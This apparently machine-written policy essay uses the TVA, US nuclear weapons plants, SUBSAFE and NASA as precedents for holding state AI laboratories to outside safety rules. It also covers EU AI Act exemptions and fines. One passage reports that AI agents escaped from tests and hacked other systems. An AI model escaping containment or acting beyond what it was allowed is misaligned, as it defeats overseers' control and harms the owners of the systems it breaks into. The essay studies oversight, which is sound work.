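The next long dispute began in November 1999, when the EPA ordered the TVA to fit modern pollution controls at nine coal plants on the grounds that it had rebuilt parts of them without permits. The TVA called the work routine maintenance and refused. The government sued private utilities over similar projects, but the EPA believed it couldn't sue the TVA. The Justice Department represents most federal agencies, and Davies and Probst explain that since the Reagan administration it has not let one sue another, because both answer to the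 president.

The EPA instead held its own hearing, and its appeals board upheld about half of the charges. The TVA, which has its own lawyers, took the matter to a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. The Justice Department argued that the court had no real dispute to decide, since the president could dismiss the heads of both agencies. The court rejected that argument in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2002). In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Whitman* (2003), it held that the EPA's order had no legal force and that the TVA was "free to ignore" it until the EPA proved a violation before a trial judge. The same reasoning would protect a private utility, but the EPA could take that utility to trial.

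States and citizens' groups could also sue the TVA. Section 304 of the Clean Air Act lets outsiders sue polluters, including federal ones, and the *TVA Consent Decree* (2011) lists Alabama, Kentucky, North Carolina and Tennessee as plaintiffs under that section. North Carolina also won a separate ruling in January 2009 that four TVA plants were a public nuisance. TVA (2009) objected that the plants were within their permit limits, and a higher court reversed the ruling in 2010.

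The TVA settled with the EPA, the states and the citizens' groups in April 2011. It agreed to close 18 coal-fired units and spend an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion on pollution controls, which would cut its sulfur dioxide emissions by 67 percent from their 2008 level, according to the EPA's *Tennessee Valley Authority Clean Air Act Settlement* (2011). Facing South's *Landmark TVA pollution settlement will help the South breathe easier* (2011) reports that a judge approved the final agreement that June, ending a decade of litigation.

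The closures and the spending are strong evidence that outsiders can constrain a state-owned body, although the TVA might have closed some of the units anyway because many of its plants dated from the 1950s. The $10 million fine hardly mattered, since it was at most one three-hundredth of the cost of the new equipment. The plants changed because of a binding agreement to install controls or shut down, which came almost twelve years after the EPA's first order.

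The TVA was also easier to hold to account than most public bodies. It is a separate legal entity that pays its costs from electricity sales rather than taxes, so a court could order it to spend billions without waiting for Congress to vote the funds. An AI laboratory inside a ministry would have no customers to charge. Unless a law gave outsiders the right to sue it, only other parts of the government could enforce the rules.

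### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act applies to public bodies in principle. Its definition of a provider includes a public authority that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, so a ministry that builds a tool for screening benefit claims has much the same duties as a company that sells one. People can complain to a national authority about a breach, but the Act itself has no equivalent of section 304.

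The EU AI Act excludes much of what states want AI for. Article 2 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever operates them, including an army's contractors. If a hospital or police force later uses the army's translation system, the Act applies to that use. A developer that sells one system to both soldiers and hospitals must meet the Act's requirements for the civilian product, but no EU regulator will examine the system's military use.

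The Act also exempts systems and models built solely for scientific research, along with most research and testing before a product reaches the market. A state laboratory that never offers its model to anyone could remain exempt for years, even if the model were as capable as a commercial one.

Private developers may benefit from the same gap. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption excludes such testing from the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

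### Fines on public authorities

The AI Act lets each member state decide how far its regulators may fine its own public authorities. The EU's 2016 data protection law has a similar clause. Germany used it to exempt most public authorities from fines, and France's regulator can't fine the state. The AI Act caps fines on the EU's own institutions at €1.5 million for using a banned form of AI. A company that did the same could be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

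The Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, but a state laboratory without sales could owe at most €15 million. The safety test in the earlier example would cost at least that much, and the laboratory would compare this cost with the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

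The power to restrict a model's sale doesn't depend on turnover. A restriction could deprive a company of customers in 27 countries, but it would have little effect on a government that built a model mainly for its own offices.

The Commission has an advantage over a national regulator because it isn't part of the government it would be fining. The money leaves the country's treasury, and a national minister can't simply cancel the penalty. But a state can pay and continue the activity it was fined for. In May 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop mining at Turów, a coal mine run by a state-controlled company, while the court considered a Czech complaint about groundwater. Poland kept the mine open. The court then imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day, and when Poland refused to pay, the Commission deducted about €68 million from its EU funds. The mine was still running when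 Poland and the Czech Republic settled in February 2022.

### How champions lobbied over the Act

A company with political allies can seek relief from a rule while legislators are still writing it. In 2023 the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha campaigned against binding requirements for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. They argued that the law should regulate particular uses of AI and that heavy requirements on the models would leave Europe dependent on American companies. The French state investment bank owned shares in Mistral, and Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company.

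Their governments took up the argument, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first for breaking them. The European Parliament wanted binding rules, and the disagreement put the whole law at risk a few weeks before negotiators had to finish it.

The three governments didn't get what they asked for. The final Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, the Act presumes it poses a systemic risk. The provider must then test it for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

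The result still included terms the companies could welcome. In 2023, few models in the world seemed to reach the threshold. Developers of open models were exempt from some of the paperwork, a code of practice became one way to show compliance, and fines for general-purpose models began a year after the duties. It is hard to know how much of this the lobbying achieved, because a compromise among 27 governments and a parliament would probably have included similar concessions anyway. Both companies signed the code of practice in 2025.

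The case for sparing a European champion also soon became less convincing. In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. A government that weakens a safety rule to protect a national company can't be sure the company will stay independent of foreign ones, and the weaker rule applies to every company.

### Separating the owner from the regulator

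The usual remedy for these conflicts is to separate a company's owners from its regulators. The US Congress did something similar in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In Modern Diplomacy's *Sovereign AI, but Who Watches the State?* (2026), the security specialist Raditio Ghifiardi argues that several countries are now building AI industries without that separation.

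Ghifiardi's main example is Indonesia. Danantara, a state holding company with nearly $1 trillion in assets, invests in data centers and minerals for semiconductors and has taken over functions that used to belong to a ministry. He asks where a citizen could complain about an unsafe AI model if the body that hears the complaint also depends on the developer's dividends.

In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, individual leaders also have this conflict of interest. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both G42 and MGX, the UAE's state AI investment fund, of which G42 is a founding partner. He also chairs a government council that helps set the country's AI policy. Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs both Humain, the state AI company, and the board of the authority responsible for AI policy. An official in either country who wanted to delay a model would have to overrule the person who chairs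 both the AI company and the policy body.

Ghifiardi prefers the arrangements in India, Brazil and South Africa. India gives developers grants and computing time instead of buying shares. Brazil funds AI through a development bank and leaves regulation to a data protection authority and a proposed AI law. South Africa's policy framework assigns policy, enforcement and infrastructure security to different bodies.

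The contrast is less sharp than it looks. India's electronics and IT ministry runs the grant program and also sets AI policy, so the failure of a model it funded could embarrass it even though it owns no shares. Much of the Brazilian and South African regulation had not yet been put into practice when Ghifiardi wrote. He gives no example from any of the countries of a safety decision that depended on whether owner and regulator were separate. For now the argument rests on reasoning about incentives and on evidence from older industries such as oil.

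China's experience suggests that separation isn't enough. One agency held the state's shares in Sinopec and another enforced the pollution rules, as Ghifiardi would recommend, but the company could still disregard the regulator because the company's head ranked at least as high. The EPA and the TVA were separate too. The regulator of a state AI program would need enough standing to give orders to the program's director, and some way to enforce them without asking the minister who wants the program finished.

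### The American testing framework

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and Lawfare's analysis treats the result as licensing in practice.

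It isn't publicly known whether the framework covers the government's own systems. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still withholding details in early November. The order's design suggests it would miss many government systems, because it counts the testing period back from a release.

If the Pentagon buys a model that is also sold to the public, somebody may have tested it before its public release. But a test for public dangers, such as help with hacking, does little to measure how well the model picks out targets. A special version that a company trains for a classified network may never have a public release, and the same is true of a model that a Department of Energy laboratory trains for its own scientists under the Genesis Mission. The White House purchasing rules don't make up for the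 missing tests, because they have exemptions for defense and research.

The framework would need to require a tester outside the program with the authority to hold up deployment, even though extending it to these systems would be simple on paper. Requiring access would add little, because the government already has access to its own models. A Commerce Department office that objected to a Pentagon system would be in much the same position as the EPA was with the TVA, except that the Pentagon has more money and more allies in Congress. The Justice Department would probably not let the two departments litigate the dispute.

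The president could settle such a dispute in a day by ordering the Pentagon to wait, which is faster than any remedy against a private company. Davies and Probst observe that overruling an agency hurts presidents politically, so they do it sparingly, and that agencies sometimes resist even when overruled. A safety office that relied on the president would have to persuade him to delay a program he may have announced himself.

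## How outside law came to bind the US nuclear weapons complex

The US nuclear weapons complex is probably the closest precedent for a state AI laboratory. It was a network of plants and laboratories that made plutonium, enriched uranium and warheads. It had no customers or investors, most of its work was secret, and for almost four decades the agency that ran it also decided whether it was safe. From 1984, judges, state governments and Congress imposed outside rules on it, and the plants' responses are fairly well documented.

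### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb project. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and told the commission to help the new industry grow and to decide whether its reactors were safe enough to license. These jobs conflicted. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts doubted that the emergency cooling systems in new power reactors would work, while the commission was hoping for hundreds more reactors.

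Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing civilian reactors. The weapons plants went to a research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, and nobody outside that department licensed them.

Congress left the weapons plants out partly because the licensing system it was transferring to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had never covered them. The Atomic Energy Commission had licensed private companies but not its own facilities. Another reason was that the complaints behind the old commission's breakup concerned power reactors, which had critics and public hearings. People who lived near the weapons plants mostly didn't know enough to complain, and the military wanted the warheads. The 1974 law did give the new regulator authority over some long-term storage sites for the government's most radioactive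 waste, so Congress must have thought outside licensing of government nuclear sites was possible. The law also left out the Navy's submarine reactors, but they had a strict safety authority of their own.

The same field office could therefore be responsible for a weapons plant's output and for its safety.

### Hazardous waste at Oak Ridge

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, a law about ordinary chemical waste, opened the nuclear weapons plants to outsiders. It requires anyone who treats, stores or disposes of hazardous waste to have a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or from a state with an approved program. The act covers federal agencies and lets citizens sue them, but it doesn't apply to activities under the Atomic Energy Act where the two laws are inconsistent.

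The Department of Energy argued that this exception covered its weapons plants completely. The Department of Justice's *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984) sets out that argument. The Atomic Energy Act gave states no part in permitting federal plants, let the Department of Energy write its own waste standards, and restricted access to weapons data. But the waste law gave state and federal inspectors access to the sites and made much of the information public. The EPA replied that the laws had to be compared rule by rule.

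In February 1984 the Justice Department sided with the EPA. The Energy Department still did not have to follow a rule if doing so would reveal weapons data, prevent authorized nuclear work or conflict with needs unique to making nuclear material. No state could close a plant for breaking such a rule, and the president could exempt any facility in the "paramount interest" of the country.

By then two environmental groups had gone to court. In May 1983 the department had admitted that Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that makes warhead components, released about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Y-12 had used the mercury to separate lithium for hydrogen bombs. The department had kept the quantity secret because a rival government could have used it to estimate how much lithium the plant made, but this secrecy also kept the plant's neighbors from learning about the pollution.

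On April 13, 1984, a federal judge in Tennessee ruled in *LEAF v. Hodel* that the hazardous waste law applied to Y-12. The judge also found that the plant had broken the clean water law by discharging pollutants without permits, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984).

The department did not appeal, and it began applying for hazardous waste permits at its other plants. The clearest record of a change at Y-12, which made parts for hydrogen bombs, concerns a minor one. Workers had been flushing coal ash from the site's steam plant into a flooded quarry. The Department of Energy (1992) explained that Tennessee officials had declared this a violation of the state's water law and that the plant was "consequently" ending the discharge. In April 1990, Y-12 finished a system for handling part of the ash dry.

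*LEAF* made the department treat its chemical waste as a private manufacturer would. It didn't cover purely radioactive material or limit how many warhead parts Y-12 could make. In 1987 the department accepted that the law also covered "mixed" waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous and made up much of the weapons plants' waste.

The environmental groups won because Congress had already written detailed rules for all of industry and had explicitly applied them to federal facilities. No American statute does this for AI. If a citizens' group suspected that Los Alamos was training a model unsafely, it would have no permit requirement to ask a judge to enforce. A state AI law could not bind the laboratory either, unless Congress clearly said so.

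### Disclosures at Fernald and Hanford

In late 1984 people living near Fernald, a uranium-processing plant outside Cincinnati, learned that the plant had released nearly 300 pounds of uranium dust through a faulty filter, and that uranium had been in some of their wells for years. They sued the contractor, National Lead of Ohio, in January 1985. The case settled in 1989 for $78 million, which the Energy Department paid because it had promised to cover the contractor's liabilities.

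The State of Ohio sued the Department of Energy in 1986 over chemical waste and water pollution from its Fernald plant. The department settled most of the case in a consent decree, an agreement that a judge can enforce, and had to bring the plant's waste handling within the law. It stopped production at Fernald in July 1989.

Campaigners and reporters used the Freedom of Information Act to seek records from Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, and in February 1986 the Department of Energy released about 19,000 pages of old documents. They described the Green Run of December 1949, when the plant deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine so that the Air Force could practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 released perhaps 20 curies of radioactive iodine. Nobody had warned the people living downwind of Hanford, who learned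 of the Green Run 36 years later.

The Hanford documents had a political effect, but they did not by themselves stop anything, since the largest releases had ended decades earlier. Greg Sosson, a senior department official, attributes the creation of an outside safety board to "growing concerns" about how well the department protected workers and the public (Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*).

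### A board that can only recommend

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988. The president nominates its five members, who must be experts in nuclear safety, and the Senate confirms them. The board can't issue a license, fine anyone or order a plant to stop. Members of Congress who wanted a stronger regulator had to compromise with others who feared for warhead production.

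The board's influence starts with its staff's security clearances, which let them read classified documents, attend internal meetings and work full time at the larger sites. Secrecy defeated the plaintiffs in the state secrets cases, but a cleared inspector can study a secret process without making it public.

The board then posts its inspectors' weekly reports and its letters to the department, with the secret parts removed. Members of Congress, reporters and union officials learn about a blocked fire door or a missed test that they would otherwise hear about only after an accident.

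When the board issues a formal recommendation, the energy secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing. The answer is public, so if an accident follows a rejection, everyone can see who refused the advice. If the secretary accepts, a plan for carrying out the recommendation is due within 90 days. If the department can't afford to comply, or if complying would keep it from making the warheads the president has ordered, the secretary must report that to the president and Congress. The secretary can therefore still put production before safety, but must admit it in writing.

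This pressure seems to have been enough for a long time. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an undated history, records no formal rejection of a recommendation since the board's founding. This is limited evidence, because the board may have avoided recommending things it expected the secretary to refuse, and the secretary could accept a recommendation without acting on it. The department has since rejected a 2019 recommendation on protecting workers from a major accident at the Savannah River tritium plant in South Carolina. The board responded by demanding an annual report on safety improvements there, which it can do because its reporting requirements legally bind the secretary. In 2026 the department missed the deadline for that report too.

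### The Hanford agreement

Washington State had a stronger position than the board because it could enforce the hazardous waste law. Under threat of a lawsuit, the Energy Department signed an agreement with the state and the EPA in May 1989 that set more than 150 deadlines over 30 years for cleaning up Hanford. The state could go to court if the department missed one.

Hanford had been pouring contaminated liquids into the ground since the 1940s. The agreement gave it until June 1995 to stop discharging them untreated, and it met that deadline. The department did much worse on the hardest task, turning the waste in Hanford's underground tanks into glass. The original schedule had a glass plant starting in 1999, but it didn't start until October 2025, after repeated renegotiations and a further lawsuit by the state.

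Other states made similar deals. GAO's *Waste Cleanup* (2002) counted 70 compliance agreements at the department's sites, including some that courts ordered after states sued. GAO reported that the department had met 4,500 of the agreements' deadlines by the end of fiscal 2001. That count is a poor measure of how much waste was gone, since submitting a plan could count as a milestone. But the agreements gave state officials a deadline to cite each year and let them take complaints to a judge.

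### The search of Rocky Flats

On June 6, 1989, more than 70 FBI and EPA agents searched Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of warheads, known as pits. Their warrant was based on evidence that the contractor, Rockwell International, was breaking hazardous waste and clean water laws. The EPA couldn't sue the Energy Department, but Rockwell was a private company, so prosecutors could charge it for what it did at a government plant.

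In September Rockwell sued the government, arguing that it couldn't run the plant as its contract required without committing crimes, because it had no legal place to send some of the waste. Within days, the department announced that it would replace the company. In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although the grand jury had wanted them to.

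Rocky Flats stopped making pits in November 1989, and Energy Secretary James Watkins refused to restart it until the plant had dealt with a list of safety problems, including plutonium dust in the ventilation ducts. The search had embarrassed the department, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other pressures. The plant was running out of space for waste because Idaho's governor, Cecil Andrus, had begun turning away its shipments in October 1988 and Colorado limited how much mixed waste it could store. In 1990 the Safety Board recommended a formal readiness review before any restart, and the department agreed.

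According to the EPA, federal employees can face criminal penalties under the waste laws, although their agencies are immune. Earlier in 1989 a jury had convicted three civilian managers of the Army's chemical weapons program in Maryland of hazardous waste crimes. They got only probation and community service, but a conviction affects a manager personally, while a fine on an agency just moves money between government accounts.

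### Fines for past violations

Ohio settled most of its Fernald case but kept a claim for $250,000 in penalties for past violations, against which the Department of Energy claimed sovereign immunity. Ohio had been fighting over the plant for six years by the time the Supreme Court ruled, as May recounts in *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1993).

According to the opinion, printed in the Environmental Law Reporter as *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the department accepted that it needed permits and could owe "coercive" fines, which a court uses to make someone obey an order. It objected only to "punitive" fines for past violations. In April 1992 the Court agreed with the department, because Congress can give up the government's immunity only in unequivocal words and had not done so for punitive fines in either the waste law or the water law. Three justices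 would have allowed the fines under the water law.

The distinction matters a lot for incentives because, without punitive fines, a plant can break the law without penalty until somebody sues and wins. Suppose a plant saves $1 million a year by storing waste illegally, and the state needs three years to get a court order. If the state can impose only coercive fines, the plant can obey on the day of the order, owe nothing and keep the $3 million. If the state can also impose punitive fines of $25,000 for each day of the violation, the plant could owe up to $27.4 million.

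Congress responded in less than six months with the *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992*, which made federal agencies liable for "all civil and administrative penalties and fines" under the hazardous waste law. The act didn't change the Court's ruling on the clean water law or apply to past violations, so Ohio never got its $250,000.

The act also required the department to submit a treatment plan for the mixed waste at each site and then obey an order based on that plan. The waste had been piling up because few plants could treat it. The GAO reported that 16 states could approve the plans themselves and the EPA would approve them in six others. After October 1995, a site without an order risked fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation of the storage rules, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1994). New Mexico issued its order for Los Alamos in October 1995.

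One such violation lasting a whole year would have cost $9.1 million, when the federal nuclear cleanup budget was roughly $6 billion. But state fines avoid two weaknesses of a federal regulator. The money goes to a state instead of returning to the federal treasury, and the president can't order a governor to drop the case. The penalties can also be larger. After a badly packed drum from Los Alamos burst in an underground waste repository in 2014, New Mexico proposed $54 million in fines, and the department settled by agreeing to spend about $73 million on roads, water systems and other projects in the state.

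### The Safety Board loses access

The board could not impose fines and had no state government backing it, so its influence depended on access. In May 2018 the Energy Department restricted that access with Order 140.1. Defense Daily reported that the order sharply limited the board's contact with the contractors who run the plants. The department also claimed the right to decide what information the board needed and to withhold drafts and internal deliberations.

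Congress overruled most of this in the defense act for fiscal 2020. The secretary must now give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary. The secretary can refuse a person only if that person lacks a security clearance or doesn't need the information for the job. Twice a year, the board must report all refusals to Congress. The department rewrote its order, and in 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on how access would work.

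The same act later weakened the board by stopping most members from staying on after their terms ended, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). An empty seat now stays empty until the president nominates someone and the Senate confirms them. The board fell to two members in January 2025, below the three it needs to act formally. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left in October, and Patricia Lee has been the only member since then, according to Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. Before leaving, Summers delegated to senior staff the power to demand reports, ExchangeMonitor reported. But after a year without a quorum, the board can no longer issue formal recommendations (The Spokesman-Review), so the secretary has none to accept or reject.

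The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access then shrank quickly. In July 2025 the Board told Congress that the Department of Energy had denied it nothing in the previous six months (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025)). In January 2026 it complained of delays but still listed no formal denials (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026)). In July 2026 it listed eight denials and called its difficulties "the most significant in its history."

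Some of what the department withheld was routine, such as a weekly summary from Y-12, but other items bear directly on dangerous work. The department withheld the technical reviews behind its decision to exempt two facilities at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and takes apart warheads, from rules requiring hazard analyses of nuclear facilities. It also withheld schedules of plutonium experiments in Nevada. In March 2026 it paused its help with a review of Pantex's electrical testers, so the board could not complete the review. The testers check warhead components and could be dangerous if they sent the wrong current into a warhead.

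The department explained its position in a memo of March 10, 2026, written by Sosson and James McConnell of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that makes warheads. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board attached the memo to a letter of protest. Sosson and McConnell pointed out that the board is an advisory body and that its functions don't include the safety of the weapons themselves. They told field offices not to share drafts. If a request might exceed the board's authority, the offices were to send it to headquarters and the lawyers.

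They are right that not every building at a weapons site is a defense nuclear facility, and that the board has no authority over the others. Their case for withholding drafts looks weak. Congress had rejected the same claim six years earlier, and the law forbids the board to publish deliberative information, a rule that would be pointless if the board couldn't have any. The law also entitles the board to whatever weapons information it needs for its work. But the board, like the EPA in its dispute with the TVA, would probably struggle to take the department to court. The board asked the secretary for a reply by May 30 and reported in July that it had received none.

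In July the board also stopped posting its inspectors' reports while it worked with the department on how to review them for sensitive material, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The president had nominated nobody to the board in his second term, although he asked Congress for slightly more money for it. The board still told Congress about a June fire at Los Alamos, the fourth preventable one since 2023 in the sealed boxes where workers handle plutonium (Horwath, 2026, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*). A September staff report on two near-accidents at the New Mexico waste repository reached the press in October through ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026). The dispute was still unresolved in late November, when Neugeboren (2026) described the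 restrictions in Nevada in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

Meanwhile the department was changing the rules that the board would normally comment on. In August 2026 it revised 46 of its directives and canceled four under Project Velocity, which it presents as a shift from following procedures to being accountable for results. In a November letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators asked the department's inspector general whether contractors had helped write the changes and whether anyone had assessed the risks.

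### Did the end of the Cold War do the work?

The safety controls may have succeeded mainly because the government no longer needed the plants. In February 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington told Congress that the country was "awash in plutonium," and he put Hanford's last plutonium reactor on standby. In the regulator's inequality, falling demand lowers A, what the regulator loses by punishing a violation, because fewer powerful people object when a plant stops.

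According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), the government kept outsiders away during the Cold War to maximize production, accepted reforms as the war ended, and is now reversing them as it tries to make more warheads. The timing of events in 2018 closely fits this account. On May 10, the administration announced a plan to make 80 pits a year at two sites, and Order 140.1 followed four days later.

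But the change began too early for this to be the full explanation. The Justice Department's opinion and the *LEAF* ruling both date from early 1984, in the middle of President Reagan's arms buildup, when the government was spending more on warheads every year. Neither relied on the claim that the country could do without Y-12. But they also didn't put the plant's operation at risk, and the Justice Department had taken care that the waste law couldn't stop it.

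Rocky Flats is a harder test because the government still badly wanted its pits. No other plant made them, and the Navy was waiting for the W88, a new warhead for its Trident submarines. The plant stopped production in November 1989, the month the Berlin Wall opened, but the department spent the next two years and a great deal of money trying to restart it. President Bush canceled further W88 production only in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Safety and environmental problems therefore held up the weapon for 26 months while the government was still trying to build it. The plant would probably have reopened if the Soviet Union had not collapsed, so the controls account for the delay but not the closure.

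The Savannah River reactors made tritium, a gas that warheads need and that decays by about 5.5 percent a year. The Department of Energy shut them down over safety problems in 1988, although it had no other source of tritium. It spent more than $1 billion to get one running again, but by the time that reactor restarted briefly in 1992, arms cuts had removed most of the need for new tritium.

The rival explanation is stronger at Fernald and Hanford. Demand for their products was falling when the department agreed to clean up the sites, and it could promise a state a cleanup much more easily than a cut in warhead production.

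The revival of pit production is a newer test. The Safety Board has lost access, as the Cold War explanation would predict. But in September 2024 a federal judge in South Carolina ruled that the department had broken environmental law by choosing to make pits at two sites without properly studying the alternatives. In a settlement the following January, the department agreed to do a nationwide study and to keep nuclear material out of the main building of its new Savannah River plant until the study was finished. The plant wasn't due to open until the 2030s, though, so the promise may not delay it.

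## Accidents, inquiries and independent safety authorities

The American nuclear weapons plants came under outside law mainly through lawsuits and the release of old documents. Other state programs changed after accidents, usually in the same sequence. People outside the program could see that something had gone wrong, and the program disclosed the cause or failed to hide it. An inquiry then assigned responsibility, and the government set up a new safety authority or strengthened an old one. The sequence can stop at any step. Even if it is completed, the reform may not last, because officials are most willing to grant powers and budgets right after an accident.

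### USS Thresher and SUBSAFE

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank off New England during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) described the most likely one to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. In that account, a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water shorted out electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

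The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new method, and 14 percent fell below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard. But the inspectors were allowed to test only if they did not delay the ship, and it went to sea.

The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. In June 1963 it created SUBSAFE, a program to certify that a submarine will keep water out and can surface if it floods. SUBSAFE covers nothing else, and other offices deal with fires, weapons and reactors.

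Certification applies to a submarine's design, materials, construction and testing. Every job on a part that keeps the sea out must leave a signed record, such as a weld form or a pressure-test result. Without the record there is no certification, no matter who did the work or how well. Anyone who repairs or otherwise works on a certified system must document its return to a certified state.

The submarine needs approval before its sea trials and again before unrestricted service. Three offices take part in the decision. The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the engineering standards and approves any exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. The manager presents the evidence to a certifying official with the other two present, and any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The auditors sample the work on each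 submarine and check whether shipyards, contractors and the Navy's own headquarters follow the rules.

SUBSAFE isn't independent of the Navy, and the official who signs the certificate for a new submarine also runs submarine programs. It works by requiring that official to decide in front of people who can object and who aren't responsible for keeping the program on schedule.

### The loss record

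From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the next 60 years it lost one, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men, according to Sullivan and NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023). The Navy had built Scorpion before Thresher sank and had never certified it under SUBSAFE. Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss, but that is hard to know because the Navy also says the cause is unknown.

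This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because the 16 include primitive early boats and many sank for reasons the program doesn't address. Between the Second World War and SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines in about 18 years: one to a battery fire, one to a collision, and Thresher to flooding. If flooding had continued to sink one submarine every 18 years on average, the expected number of further losses by 2023 would have been three or four, and the chance of losing none about 4 percent. If Scorpion flooded too, the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 15 percent. That is fairly good evidence for SUBSAFE, but the rate is based on a single accident. USS San Francisco provides more direct evidence. It hit an undersea mountain in 2005 and still got home, and two officers credited SUBSAFE, according to The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not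 happen* (2013).

The program weakened, but no further accident revealed it. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found that years of success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy made the safety office an independent organization only in September 1985, 22 years after the loss of Thresher. Sullivan said that the loss of the space shuttle Challenger the following January gave the review more urgency.

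SUBSAFE also needed little publicity. The U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of a Court of Inquiry* (1963) shows that the court met behind closed doors, and the Navy began releasing most of that record only in 2020, after a retired submarine captain sued. The public knew that Thresher had sunk, and a congressional committee took testimony. The Navy also had its own reason to act, because a submarine must survive its dives to be useful as a weapon.

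### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, the office that runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, is responsible for both production and safety, contrary to the usual advice to separate them. It designs the reactors, oversees their construction and decides whether they are safe to operate. Admiral Hyman Rickover built up the office from the late 1940s and led it until 1982. Its director holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy and serves for eight years, under a 1982 order that Congress later wrote into law. With a term that long, the director will probably still be in office long after an officer who wants to skip a reactor test to meet a deadline has changed jobs.

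The office reports no reactor accident in its history. Soviet naval reactors, which served a rival program with the same strategic purpose, had several accidents. In 1985 a reactor exploded during refueling near Vladivostok and killed ten men, and the government kept the explosion secret for years.

It is hard to say how much of the American record comes from the office's structure and how much from Rickover, who personally interviewed officers for the nuclear program and was notoriously hard to overrule. A new AI project that copied the eight-year term might still not find a director with his standards.

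### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's safety staff had no veto and little protection from the managers whose work they checked. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit because the boosters' rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing its crew of seven.

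President Reagan appointed a commission, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, that held many of its hearings in public. It reported in June that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion with Thiokol. At the NASA center responsible for the boosters, safety staff answered to the head of the engineering work they were checking. NASA had also cut its safety staff while it was trying to reach 24 flights a year.

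The shuttle didn't fly for 32 months while NASA redesigned the booster joints. NASA also created a safety office at its headquarters that reported directly to the administrator, but this reform didn't change enough at lower levels of the agency. In January 2003, foam from the fuel tank struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers tried to get military images of the damage, but managers turned them down. Columbia broke up on its return on February 1, killing another seven people.

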